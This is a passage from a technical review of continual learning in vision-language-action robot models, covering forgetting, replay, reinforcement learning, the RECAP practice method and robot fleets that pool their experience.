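A low score on an old task can exaggerate what a network has lost. Hetherington and Seidenberg's small networks sometimes relearned quickly after failing every test. Liu and colleagues found something similar in $\pi_0$. They took the vision and language part of the model after it had learned a later task, retrained the model on the earlier task, and counted the training steps it needed to regain its best score. It needed 6% to 7% of the original training on three suites and about 10% on LIBERO-10. The small transformer needed more than its original training on three of the suites and about a third of it on LIBERO-Goal.

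They also combined parts of the model from before and after it learned the later task. Pairing the newer vision and language part with the older action head hurt old skills more than pairing the older vision and language part with the newer action head. In $\pi_0$, most of the damage seems to affect how the model interprets images and instructions, while it retains the movements themselves better.

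Fast recovery would make repairs easy, but has limited value for a robot in service. The experiment measured recovery after only one further task, and it used all the demonstrations for the old task. A developer who still has those demonstrations could have replayed some of them and avoided the loss. Someone also has to notice that the skill is gone, and in a home they may find out when the robot drops a cup.

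### Ten tasks on real arms

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* that simulated tests make VLAs look more robust than they are. They give three reasons. The tasks in the LIBERO benchmark are too similar, since the arm, the surroundings and the type of movement hardly change. Developers often include such benchmarks in pretraining data, so a model that appears to remember a task may be drawing on pretraining. Earlier studies also scaled the robot's actions with statistics from the whole sequence of tasks, including tasks the robot had not yet seen.

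The objection about scaling matters because a policy outputs numbers in a standard range, which software must convert into physical movements. Suppose the largest movement in the first task is 10 centimetres, so an output of 1 means 10 centimetres. If the software recalculates the scale for a second task with 40-centimetre movements, the same output moves the arm four times as far and ruins the first skill, even if no weight has changed. Calculating one scale from all the tasks avoids this, but a robot in service has no data on future tasks. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by keeping the first task's scale throughout, which works if the first task includes a wide enough range of movement.

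Their own test used two real arms, four cameras and 4,000 demonstrations. Five tasks needed one arm, such as hanging a cup or folding a towel, and five needed both, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a bag into a box. They trained all 2.7 billion weights of $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, giving partial credit for completed steps.

After training on the five one-arm tasks in sequence without replay, the model had an average score of 31.4. Its score for hanging the cup, the second task, was zero. Its scores on the four earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 81.0 points since it first learned them. In the two-arm sequence, the average drop was 68.6 points. With replay, the model finished both sequences with an average score of 97.2 and no average drop.

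These results do not show that real robots forget more than simulated ones. Liu and colleagues' models also forgot heavily without replay, with NBTs between 0.56 and 0.76, and kept their skills with it. Zhu and colleagues needed very little old data, and the average loss was only about 9 points when they cut the store to 0.2%. But they always kept at least one complete demonstration of each task, which at 30 camera frames a second contains far more data than the ten isolated samples in the smallest LIBERO store. The same percentage therefore means quite different amounts of data in the two papers.

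The full sequence of ten tasks, which alternated between one arm and two, supports their warning better. The replay settings that had worked on five similar tasks failed to protect the two-arm skills. Zhu and colleagues explain that the other arm stays still in a one-arm task, so the network learns to suppress that arm's movements. They raised the share of replayed batches from 20% to 30% and drew two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm examples. With those changes, the average loss over ten tasks was 2.7 points. A developer whose robot is already in service would have to find such settings before knowing which tasks come next.

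They did not run the ten-task sequence without replay, so the collapse they report comes from the five-task sequences. They also list only one random seed for training and do not state how many attempts each score is based on. Their finding that sequential training with replay beat training on all the tasks at once, for the same number of steps, also warrants caution, because most of the gap in the one-arm sequence comes from a single task, pressing a button, where joint training scored 33.3.

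*Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports success at the end of a sequence, which the averages from Liu and colleagues leave out. After ten LIBERO tasks, plain sequential training left a model with 7.8% average success, all of it from the last task. Replay raised the average to 70.2%, but the robot's success rate was zero on one task and at least 70% on each of the others.

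Their own method, LifelongVLA, trains two small sets of additional weights. One learns quickly from the new task, while the other changes slowly and learns only from stored examples and from imitating the previous version of the model. Another component sets how much each contributes in a given situation. This raised final success to 83.2%, close to the 89.6% of a model trained on all ten tasks together. The method also stores compact internal features instead of raw images, which cuts memory from about 168 to 96 megabytes per task. On a real arm, it learned five tasks from 50 demonstrations each and succeeded over 80% of the time on every task. He and colleagues acknowledge that they need longer and more varied sequences, in different orders, to judge stability over time.

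### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

All of these results come from imitation learning. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train VLAs on one task after another, without data from earlier tasks, and found almost no forgetting.

Their main experiments used a model with 7 billion weights on five tasks from each of three LIBERO suites. For each task, the simulated robot made groups of eight attempts. The training compared each attempt's reward $R$ with the average $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of its group:

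$$\hat{A} = \frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then has a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every attempt's reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group.

They also limited how the weights could change by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large grid of weights $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin grids, $W = W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, two thin grids of width 32 contain about 262,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

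On LIBERO-Spatial, success on the five tasks rose from 56.9% to 81.2%, while success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points. The average fell by 1.0 points on one of the other two suites and rose by 2.4 points on the other. Adding EWC lowered final success on LIBERO-Spatial to 66.1%, and adding replay made almost no difference. There was also little forgetting over a longer sequence of 30 tasks.

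When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation in simulation, the average loss on earlier tasks jumped from 0.3 to 78.7 points. Zhu and colleagues' real arms had lost 81.0 and 68.6 points. Hu's imitation experiment is the most useful for comparing the papers, since both trained by imitation on sequences of five tasks and measured forgetting with the same formula, apart from the sign. The scoring and models differ, so the close match may be partly luck, but in both papers a VLA forgot severely when it learned tasks one after another by imitation.

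Hu and colleagues take their explanation of the difference from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). A model forgets more, the argument goes, when its new policy $\pi_\theta$ moves further from the original policy $\pi_0$ (here any starting policy, not the model of that name). The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is large when the new policy often chooses actions that the old one almost never chose:

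$$D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

A hypothetical robot picks up cups by the handle 70% of the time, by the rim 29.9%, and from below 0.1%. It now meets a cup with a broken handle, which it can lift by the rim or from below. A demonstrator always lifts the cup from below. If the robot learns by imitation to use only that grip, its divergence from its original behavior is $\log(1/0.001)$, or about 6.9. With reinforcement learning, the robot learns from its own attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it tries the rim about 299 times and the grip from below about once. Nearly all its rewards come from the rim, so it will probably settle on that grip, with a divergence of $\log(1/0.299)$, or about 1.2. Both methods solve the new problem, but reinforcement learning changes the robot's behavior less.

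The example also shows a limit of the argument. If the demonstrator had used the rim, imitation would have moved the policy no further than reinforcement learning did, because the shift depends on how far the training data lies from what the robot would already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that divergence on the new task correlates with forgetting of the old ones, but this does not show that one causes the other.

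A single reward for a whole attempt also carries much less information than a demonstration, which specifies the action at every step. Hu and colleagues calculate that about 50,000 attempts supplied far less information than the 100 million adjustable numbers in their LoRA grids could hold. They suggest this is why LoRA did not hinder learning.

Reinforcement learning alone did not prevent forgetting. When Hu and colleagues removed LoRA and trained all the weights, success on earlier tasks dropped by 40.9 points and final success fell to 7.3%. A few layers of the network had changed far more than the rest. The other training settings were kept identical, so smaller weight updates might have caused less forgetting. With a network of only 12 million weights, success on earlier tasks dropped by 11.4 points, but final success fell from 66.8% to 13.1%. LoRA alone was not enough either, since Liu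 and colleagues used it in most of $\pi_0$ and still saw severe forgetting without replay.

Hu and colleagues' result is also limited by their choice of tasks. The model already succeeded at them some of the time, so training mostly made existing skills more reliable. A robot that has never succeeded at folding a shirt gets no reward to learn from, so someone would have to demonstrate it first, and training on demonstrations is the kind that causes forgetting. None of these papers shows that a VLA can learn wholly new skills one after another from its own attempts, without old data.

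The method would also be slow on hardware. Two of the suites used 10,240 attempts per task. At 30 seconds an attempt, that is about 85 hours of continuous work for one robot, not counting the time to put the objects back. Hu and colleagues leave real robots to future work. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) proposes a form of reinforcement learning called LifeLong-RFT, which needs no live feedback from the environment or separately trained reward model. The model still learns from action chunks that it generates itself, but the method scores them on three measures. The paper reports strong multi-task results on LIBERO, another simulator and real tasks. If *RL's Razor* is right that learning from the model's own actions limits forgetting, this approach could keep that benefit without thousands of real attempts, although a chunk's score is weaker evidence of success than a completed task.

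### Losing the ability to learn

A robot can remember every task it has learned and still become worse at learning new ones. This gradual decline as training continues is called loss of plasticity. NBT cannot reveal it, because NBT measures forgetting, and a network that fails to learn a new task has no skill at that task to lose.

This decline is gradual, whereas protecting old skills can make new tasks harder to learn from the start. EWC had this effect, and so did heavy replay in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. When half of all training batches came from old tasks, the robot kept its old skills best but adapted poorly to new ones. A developer can correct that by changing a setting, but gradual loss of plasticity is harder to fix because the weights have become less suitable for further training.

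A developer can check whether a robot is losing its ability to learn by comparing its score on each new task with that of a fresh copy of the pretrained model trained on that task alone. When Zhu and colleagues did this over ten tasks, the robot that had learned them in sequence scored 8.7 points higher on average than the fresh copies, so earlier tasks were still helping it learn. A gradual loss might only appear after far more than ten tasks. Restarting from the pretrained model at each round avoids the problem, and so does storing experience outside the weights.

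### What ten tasks cannot show about years of service

A manufacturer that retrained its robots every month would make 60 updates in five years. If each update lowered an old skill's success rate by 1% of its current value, a skill that started at 95% would end at about 52%. It is unknown whether small losses accumulate like this. Replay might correct them at each update, and Hu and colleagues' sequence of 30 tasks gives some reason to hope so, but it covers half as many updates and ran only in simulation.

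Losses of that size are also very hard to detect. He and colleagues tested each real task 50 times, which is a large number for work on hardware. With 50 attempts, chance typically shifts a 95% success rate by about 3 percentage points. To reliably detect a drop from 95% to 93%, a tester would need roughly 2,200 attempts at each skill with the old version and another 2,200 with the new one. A serious gradual decline could therefore go unnoticed in every monthly test.

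As the number of tasks grows, replay includes fewer examples of each old one. In Liu and colleagues' settings for GR00T, training on one new task uses 160,000 examples, half of them from old tasks. With nine old tasks, each one gets about 8,900 examples. With 1,000, each would get 80 unless the developer trained for longer. Storage is a smaller problem. At He and colleagues' figure of 96 megabytes per task, 1,000 tasks would take up 96 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But examples stored from a home may include images of its rooms and residents.

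The sequences also separate tasks more clearly than daily life does. Each LIBERO task has a name, a set of demonstrations and a definite end, so it is clear when to store samples. In a kitchen, the light changes with the season and a gripper wears slowly, and nothing marks the start of a new task. The robot should also forget some of what it learned. If the owner moves the cups to another cupboard, replaying last year's examples trains the robot to go to the wrong one.

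Finally, a test covers only the skills someone thought to include. Hu and colleagues tested their model on five LIBERO-Spatial tasks that were not in the training sequence. Its success rate on them fell from 51.5% to 1.1% after sequential training by imitation. A developer who tested only the tasks in the sequence would have missed this drop, and could also miss the loss of a safety behaviour, such as slowing down near a person.

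## How one robot model improved from its own attempts

A deployed robot also needs to get better at jobs it already does, and its own attempts show where it goes wrong. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence presented $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a VLA that practised making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes on real robots. The company calls its training method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of this work at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

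It is hard to work out which parts of a long attempt a robot should repeat. Physical Intelligence's *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), a post on the company's website, gives the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, at the wrong angle and then struggles to fit it into the espresso machine. If the robot learned by copying the whole attempt, it would learn the bad grasp again.

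### Scoring each second of an attempt

The pretrained model has already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Amin and colleagues fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task and then start a loop:

1. The robot attempts the task, often several hundred times. An expert watches some of the attempts and intervenes when needed. People label each attempt a success or a failure.
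2. A value function trains on all the data for the task so far and learns to predict how many steps remain before success.
3. The training program uses those predictions to mark each recorded action as better or worse than expected.
4. The policy trains on the good and the bad actions together, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, its software always requests the better kind.

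The reward behind the value function is the same for every task:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large, so a failed attempt scores worse than a slow success. Successful attempts are scored only on speed, so a neat fold that takes 150 seconds scores lower than a messy one that takes 100, unless the people who label the attempts mark the messy one as a failure.

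The value function is a separate network, smaller than the policy, that looks at the same camera images and instruction. It divides the possible values into 201 ranges and gives a probability for each, and the average of these is its prediction $V$. The advantage of an action then compares the prediction at that moment with the prediction 50 steps later:

$$A_t = \left(r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+49}\right) + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

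The robot carries out 50 commands a second, so 50 steps take one second. Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps left, which is a value of −400. After 50 steps, which give a reward of −50, it predicts 320 steps left. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot got 80 steps closer to success in 50 steps. If the cup had slipped and the new prediction were 430, the advantage would be −50 − 430 + 400 = −80. If the second had gone exactly as predicted, leaving 350 steps, the advantage would be zero.

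A crooked grasp of the portafilter gets a low score in the same way, but only if the value function can distinguish it from a straight grasp in the images. Otherwise the prediction doesn't worsen until the robot is at the machine, and an action there gets the low score instead of the grasp.

### Requesting the better kind of action

Amin and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task, so an action with an advantage of +30 could count as positive in one task but not in another. They usually chose the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the latest rollouts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, only about 10% did. The robot had learned from demonstrations to fold these reliably but slowly, and a stricter threshold selects its fastest moments.

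The policy receives the mark as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", alongside the instruction. Training omits this text 30% of the time so that the policy also learns its average behavior when neither label is given.

A made-up example shows why this improves the robot. Suppose it grasps the portafilter from the side in 70% of attempts and from above in 30%, and that 20% of the side grasps and 80% of the grasps from above get a positive mark. Positive side grasps then make up 14% of all attempts, and positive grasps from above make up 24%. When prompted for a positive action, a policy that has learned these proportions will grasp from above 63% of the time (24/38), without anyone having to demonstrate the better grasp or say which one it was.

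The developers can strengthen the effect when the robot runs, by comparing what the policy does with and without the mark:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive},\, o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the result is the policy's output for the positive request, so 63% of grasps in the example come from above. With $\beta = 2$, that share rises to 87%. Amin and colleagues normally use $\beta = 1$, and values between 1.5 and 2.5 where they help, because high settings can produce overly aggressive movements.

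Amin and colleagues exempt human corrections from the scoring and always mark them positive, assuming that experts provide good corrective actions. Otherwise, a good correction might well score badly, since stopping the robot and repositioning its arms takes time. But this rule also makes clumsy corrections examples for the robot to follow. The researchers acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts correct unevenly, so they use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own practice for speed and finer details.

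### What the robots achieved

The main measure is throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which combines speed with reliability. The table compares each final model with the same model before practice, when it had learned only from demonstrations and general pretraining. The last row reports a narrower experiment on one fault.

| Task and time limit | Practice data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
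| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 attempts a round without corrections, two rounds | Throughput up by 50%, success above 90% |
| Eleven kinds of laundry, 500 seconds | 450 autonomous and 287 corrected attempts | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 autonomous and 429 corrected attempts, one round | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
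| Box assembly, 600 seconds | 600 autonomous and 360 corrected attempts a round, two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and labelling |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up, 200 seconds | 600 attempts a round, two rounds | 97% success |

These are modest amounts of practice. If every attempt took the full time allowed, four robots would finish a round of T-shirts in about four hours, while a round of boxes would take three robots more than 50 hours each. Hu and colleagues' simulated robots needed far more practice. The tasks and starting models differ, but RECAP probably greatly reduces the practice needed by scoring every second of an attempt as well as the outcome, and by reusing all earlier data.

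In the diverse laundry task, the robot practised on everything from socks to sweaters, but the figures cover only button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. This task was the only one of the four main tasks on which the final success rate stayed below 90%.

The claims about espresso do not quite agree. According to the company's post, practice more than doubled both the success rate and the throughput, so the robot's success rate must have started below 50%. In the paper, the failure rate fell by about half, to less than 10%, which puts the starting success rate nearer 80%. The claim about failures is safer to use because it remains in the peer-reviewed abstract.

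The robots practised box assembly in a real factory. Throughput fell after the first round and reached double its original level only after the second. The success rate rose in both rounds, so the robots must have become slower in the first. Deploying the first-round policy because it succeeded more often would have given the factory fewer boxes per hour. Most of the remaining failures happened because the robots ran out of time.

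In the collar experiment, Amin and colleagues laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. Two rounds of practice raised success to 97%. The paper presents this as learning "entirely via RL", without human corrections. Its appendix, however, lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, along with about 1,000 autonomous ones. Practice clearly removed the fault, but it is uncertain whether the robot could have done so without help. (The appendix also calls the 600 autonomous box attempts "demonstrations", which may be a slip.)

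Physical Intelligence also filmed the robot working for long periods. The robot made espresso drinks from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, a span of 18 hours, although the paper gives 13 hours for this run. It also folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a home that was new to it and assembled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates. These runs suggest that the policies remain reliable over a working day, but the timed trials are better evidence of how much practice improved them.

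### Comparison with two older methods

Amin and colleagues trained models with two established methods on the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) also imitates recorded actions, but it weights each one by $e^{A/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau = 20$, an action with an advantage of +30 gets a weight of 4.5 and one with −80 gets 0.02. AWR therefore learns almost nothing from poor actions, whereas RECAP labels them as negative and still trains on them.

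Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly raises the probability of good actions and limits how much each update can change the policy. To do this, it needs the probability that the policy gave each action. A flow-matching model does not readily provide that probability, so Amin and colleagues approximated it.

Neither AWR nor PPO came close to RECAP's throughput, and both struggled to improve on the model trained from demonstrations. AWR succeeded reasonably often but folded slowly. PPO trained stably only with a very tight limit on changes to the policy, and it did not perform well under that limit.

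Amin and colleagues think the comparison slightly favours the older methods, because they were trained on better data, collected during RECAP's rounds. That is doubtful for PPO, which normally learns from fresh attempts by the policy it is updating but here had to use stored ones. The result is good evidence that PPO learns poorly from stored robot data. It is weaker evidence of how PPO would do with a constant supply of new attempts, and it covers only one fairly easy task.

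### Starting again from the pretrained model

In each new round, the developers fine-tune the original pretrained policy and value function, rather than the latest ones, on all the data the robots have collected for the task. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds, although they think continuing from the latest version might also work.

Drift can arise because each round's mistakes influence the next. Suppose the first value function scores a hasty way of folding sleeves too highly, and the policy learns it. If training continued from that policy, the second round would start with the habit already in the weights. After a restart, the habit remains only in the recorded attempts, which the new value function scores again using more evidence. Only the data carries over between rounds, and people can inspect, relabel or delete it. However, the stored data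 keeps growing, and the policy has to learn the whole task again each round.

Restarting protects the current task, but the RECAP results do not show that one robot can keep several improved skills. Each result comes from a specialist, a model fine-tuned to one type of task, so the espresso robot and the box robot run different weights. The paper reports no test of whether the espresso model can still fold a shirt. It may have lost that ability, since Liu and colleagues measured forgetting in models fine-tuned without old data.

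Every round also needs people to label the attempts, take over when the robot goes wrong, and put everything back for the next try. A wrong label would introduce errors into the value function and, through it, the policy. Amin and colleagues list this dependence on people as a limitation, along with the way the robot explores. It mostly repeats what already works, with some random variation. In the portafilter example, even a good third grasp can't earn a positive mark if the robot never tries it, so a person has to introduce it.

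They list learning in separate rounds as a third limitation, and would like to update the policy and value function while the robots work. That would speed up learning but leave less chance to test each version, and the drop in box throughput shows why testing matters.

RECAP is only part of lifelong learning as van de Ven and colleagues define it. It shows that a large VLA can correct its own faults on a real task with a few hundred attempts. It was run for at most two rounds, on one fixed task at a time, so it is still unknown whether the gains would continue over years of changing work.

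Later work has tried to combine the specialists' gains in one model. *SOP* (2026) ran two rounds of RECAP on several tasks at once with a single policy, and performance improved there too. In *$\pi_{0.7}$*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one model of about 5 billion weights on demonstrations, failures and data from robots that had already practised with reinforcement learning. They replaced RECAP's single mark with three: the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that stretch of the attempt. An operator can then request fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

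Ai and colleagues report that this one model matches the specialists on tasks such as making espresso, without any further training on the task. If that holds up, a general model can learn what the specialists learned in practice by training on their recorded attempts. This still required a large new training run, and people supplied the quality scores and mistake labels. Specialised training also continues. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test service that lets outside users upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots, so the organisation that changes a policy may no longer be the one that built it.

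### Practising up to 144 tasks together

A company can't run hundreds of attempts for every job in every home, so practice would be far more useful if it also improved tasks the robot had not practised. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested in simulation whether it does. They had $\pi_{0.5}$ pick up household objects in MolmoSpaces, a simulator of domestic rooms. Each task paired one object with one scene. Before practice, the model succeeded about 30% of the time. They trained it on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks, with 20 attempts per task in each of 10 rounds, or 15 rounds for some methods on the largest set.

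They concentrated on three ways of learning from the attempts:

- Filtered fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate its own successful attempts and discards the rest.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes 32 action chunks, and the robot carries out the one that a critic scores highest. A critic is a value function that judges a proposed action as well as the situation.
- Off-policy generative policy optimization (OGPO) trains the policy's action head to produce actions that the critic scores highly.

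All three methods improved the robot's performance on the tasks it practised. When the robot trained on several tasks, OGPO finished 43 to 50 percentage points above filtered fine-tuning, and Best-of-N finished 15 to 21 points above it.

Practice on a single task made the robot worse at picking up objects it had not practised with. As the number of tasks grew, the two methods with a critic reversed this decline. They beat the original model by up to 58 points with familiar objects in new scenes, and by up to 39 points with objects the robot had never practised with. Filtered fine-tuning gained much less.

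The kind of variety mattered as well as the amount. Practising with one object in 16 scenes hardly helped with other objects, while practising with eight objects, each in one scene, helped with both new objects and new scenes. Part of the benefit seems to come from practising with objects that resemble the new ones. Best-of-N's success rate with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks and included bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers.

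OGPO improved most overall, but with 144 training tasks it picked up wine bottles only 12% of the time, far less often than the original model. A developer who looked only at the average for new objects would have approved the robot without noticing this decline.

These losses complicate the argument from *RL's Razor* that models forget less when they learn from their own behaviour. Filtered fine-tuning trains the model only on its own successes, yet after practice on 64 tasks its success with new objects was 10.6 points below the original model's. Training only the action head reduced this drop to 2.2 points, but also eliminated most of the improvement on the practised tasks.

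Best-of-N leaves the VLA's weights unchanged, but it also did worse than the original model on new objects after practising with only one or four. The VLA still proposed the same actions, so the critic, trained on so few objects, must have been choosing worse ones. A new component that selects among a frozen network's outputs can therefore change what the robot does, even though the network keeps its abilities.

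Korniak and colleagues found no such benefit for unpractised tasks on LIBERO, where the tasks differ much more from one another. Neither of the two methods they tried there improved performance on tasks left out of training, even with 64 training tasks. Filtered fine-tuning caused considerable forgetting, while Best-of-N caused only a little. Practice picking up a spatula can help a robot pick up a knife, but these results provide no evidence that it helps the robot close a drawer.

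Korniak and colleagues describe RECAP but did not include it in their comparison, so we can't tell from the results how it ranks. AWR, which did poorly against RECAP on real T-shirts, worked well in the comparison with a different critic. Two other findings raise questions about RECAP's design that only a direct test could answer. Critics that predict a probability for each range of values, as RECAP's value function does, scaled poorly to many tasks. And a critic pretrained on 64 tasks had a head start that disappeared after one round, after which it did worse than a critic trained from scratch. They suggest loss of plasticity as a possible cause. RECAP returns to a pretrained value function every round, but it also rescales the values for each task, which may avoid the scaling problem.

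The study has no experiments on real robots, and its largest runs would take a long time on one. They involve 144 tasks, with 20 attempts at each task in each of 15 rounds, for a total of 43,200 attempts. If each attempt took 30 seconds, a single robot would need 15 days of continuous work, plus the time to put objects back between attempts.

### Faster practice on real robots

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limit of RECAP by replacing its separate rounds with learning while a physical robot practises. The researchers first fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations of the task, then freeze it. A small added network compresses what the VLA has extracted from the images into a short list of numbers, the RL token. Two more small networks learn from this token as the robot works. One outputs adjustments to the VLA's next movements, and the other estimates how good the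 adjusted movements are. Training penalises large departures from the VLA's original movements, so the robot refines a reasonable movement instead of searching for one from scratch.

Xu and colleagues tested this on four tasks that need millimetre precision or better: installing a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Within minutes to a few hours of practice, the robot did the hardest part of a task up to three times faster, and its success rate at inserting the screw rose from 20% to 65%. On some tasks, the robot was faster than when a person steered it. A supervisor still labelled every attempt.

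The large model stays fixed during this practice, as in Caltech's drone, so removing the small networks should restore the earlier behaviour exactly. The method works better for corrections of a few millimetres than for a change of strategy, because the penalty keeps the robot's actions close to the VLA's output.

*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addressed the weak exploration. In simulation, the researchers found that a robot's attempts became more and more alike during reinforcement learning, while its success levelled off too early. When they collected 1,024 attempts per update and trained on only the 512 most varied, the policy did as well as when they trained on all 1,024. Their method sorts human demonstrations into groups, such as straightening a garment before folding it or smoothing it afterwards, and gives each group a label. During practice the robot receives different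 labels, so it tries approaches it might otherwise have dropped.

After two rounds of 20 practice attempts each on a real robot, this method folded clothes successfully in 95% of tests. Evo-RL, an existing method of repeated practice, succeeded in 90%, and the starting model in 75%. Each figure comes from 20 tests, so this method beat Evo-RL by only one. Under unfamiliar lighting, it succeeded in 80% of tests and Evo-RL in 65%, still a difference of only three tests. Both forms of practice probably helped, but a larger trial is needed to show whether varied exploration adds any benefit on real robots.

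Independent evidence on RECAP is harder to interpret because other groups have had to rebuild it. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that no official code or trained model was available at submission. The team adapted an open-source reproduction to their own robot and compared only the training on marked data, without the repeated practice. They concluded that neither their method nor RECAP proved better.

Several other versions differ from the original in ways that could affect the result:

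- *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) trains its policy only on successful attempts, which removes the failures that RECAP deliberately keeps.
- *WCM* (2026) uses a different critic and updates a real robot arm over eight rounds.
- *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) adds a model that predicts future states as well as value.
- *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses RECAP as a baseline for its fleet, with a single round of practice and a separate value function for each task.

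A score for "RECAP" in one of these papers therefore measures that paper's version of the method. The only evidence for the original's gains on the espresso and box tasks still comes from experiments by the company that developed it.

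## Robot fleets that pool their experience

A fleet can divide up the slow work of practising on real robots. Sixteen robots practising for four hours collect as much experience as one robot practising nonstop for more than two and a half days. When they all train the same policy, each robot also benefits from the others' mistakes.

Google ran some of the best-known early experiments. In 2018 its robots learned to grasp objects from camera images, with one central program training on all their attempts. Google extended the approach to several tasks in 2021, and in 2023 it reported on a fleet of mobile robots that sorted waste in office buildings. Wang and colleagues point out that the first of these systems mostly learned short movements and started largely from scratch. The fleets of 2026 start from a pretrained VLA, with the aim of making it reliable.

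Later systems follow the design of *SOP*, which AGIBOT presented in January 2026. Each robot uploads its data after every attempt. A central program continuously trains the policy on a mixture of new attempts and older demonstrations, and the robots fetch the latest weights, usually within seconds or tens of seconds. They switch to the new weights between attempts so that the policy never changes during one. Every task gets an equal share of the training. Within a task, the share of new data rises when the policy's recent errors on that data are large, but always stays between 20% and 80%, which guarantees some experience replay.

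SOP is a way of running a fleet, and developers can combine it with different learning methods, including RECAP. AGIBOT's results give an early idea of how much extra robots help. After three hours, the success rate was 80.5% with one robot, 88.7% with two and 92.5% with four. Four robots reached 80% success in 72 minutes, while one robot took 174 minutes. Four times as many robots therefore made learning only 2.4 times as fast, although AGIBOT calls this nearly linear. The four robots also used more robot time in total, about 287 robot-minutes compared with 174.

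### Sixteen robots and one policy

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues built on SOP with a system called Learning While Deploying (LWD), which adds its own form of reinforcement learning. Four of their 16 two-armed robots did grocery work, which meant filling shelves, correcting misplaced items, and stocking a freezer and an open cooler. The other 12 were split into groups of three to brew tea, make fruit juice, mix cocktails and pack shoes into a box. Each of these long tasks takes three to five minutes and has five to eight marked steps.

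Before the fleet started, the networks trained on 652 hours of stored data. About half of the data was demonstrations, and another 128 hours came from attempts by earlier policies. In the remaining 188 hours, people steered the robots into awkward situations to explore how the tasks could go wrong.

The fleet then practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new data. The central learner drew roughly half of its training examples from the new attempts and half from the old store. It sent a new policy to all the robots after every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour measurement, new versions took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot, and 99% arrived within 55 seconds.

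### How LWD estimates what an action is worth

RECAP scores an action by how much the value function's prediction improves afterwards. LWD instead trains a critic that directly scores a one-second chunk of movements in a given situation. The only reward comes at the end of an attempt, so a four-minute tea ceremony provides one reward for training the critic to score about 240 chunks.

The critic bridges this gap by bootstrapping, which means that it learns from an estimate of the next situation's value instead of waiting for the final result. The number it learns to predict is

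$$y = r + \gamma^{30}\,q_\tau(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward during the chunk, $s'$ is the situation one second later, and $q_\tau(s')$ is the estimated value of that situation. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9999 per time step, with 30 steps per second, so faster successes score higher. A guaranteed success four minutes away is worth about 0.49.

Bootstrapping also lets the critic combine parts of different attempts. Suppose one robot brews the tea well and then spills it, while another brews clumsily but pours well. The second attempt raises the estimated value of having a full teapot, which in turn raises the estimated value of the first robot's brewing.

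LWD sets the estimate $q_\tau$ to a high quantile of the critic's scores for actions recorded in similar situations, because an average can hide a good method that few attempts used. To find this quantile, it trains another network to predict the whole distribution of scores, spread over 201 possible values. Suppose half of the recorded actions score 0.2, another 30% score 0.5, and the last 20% score 0.9. The average is 0.43, but the 0.84 quantile, the lowest score with at least 84% of the scores at or below it, is 0.9. Using this quantile amounts to assuming that the robot will act about as well as it did in its best recorded actions.

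Using the best score over every possible movement would be riskier, because the critic might wrongly give a high score to a movement no robot has tried, and bootstrapping would pass that error back to earlier moments.

LWD lowers the quantile when the distribution is more spread out:

$$\tau = \tau_{\text{base}} - 0.3H$$

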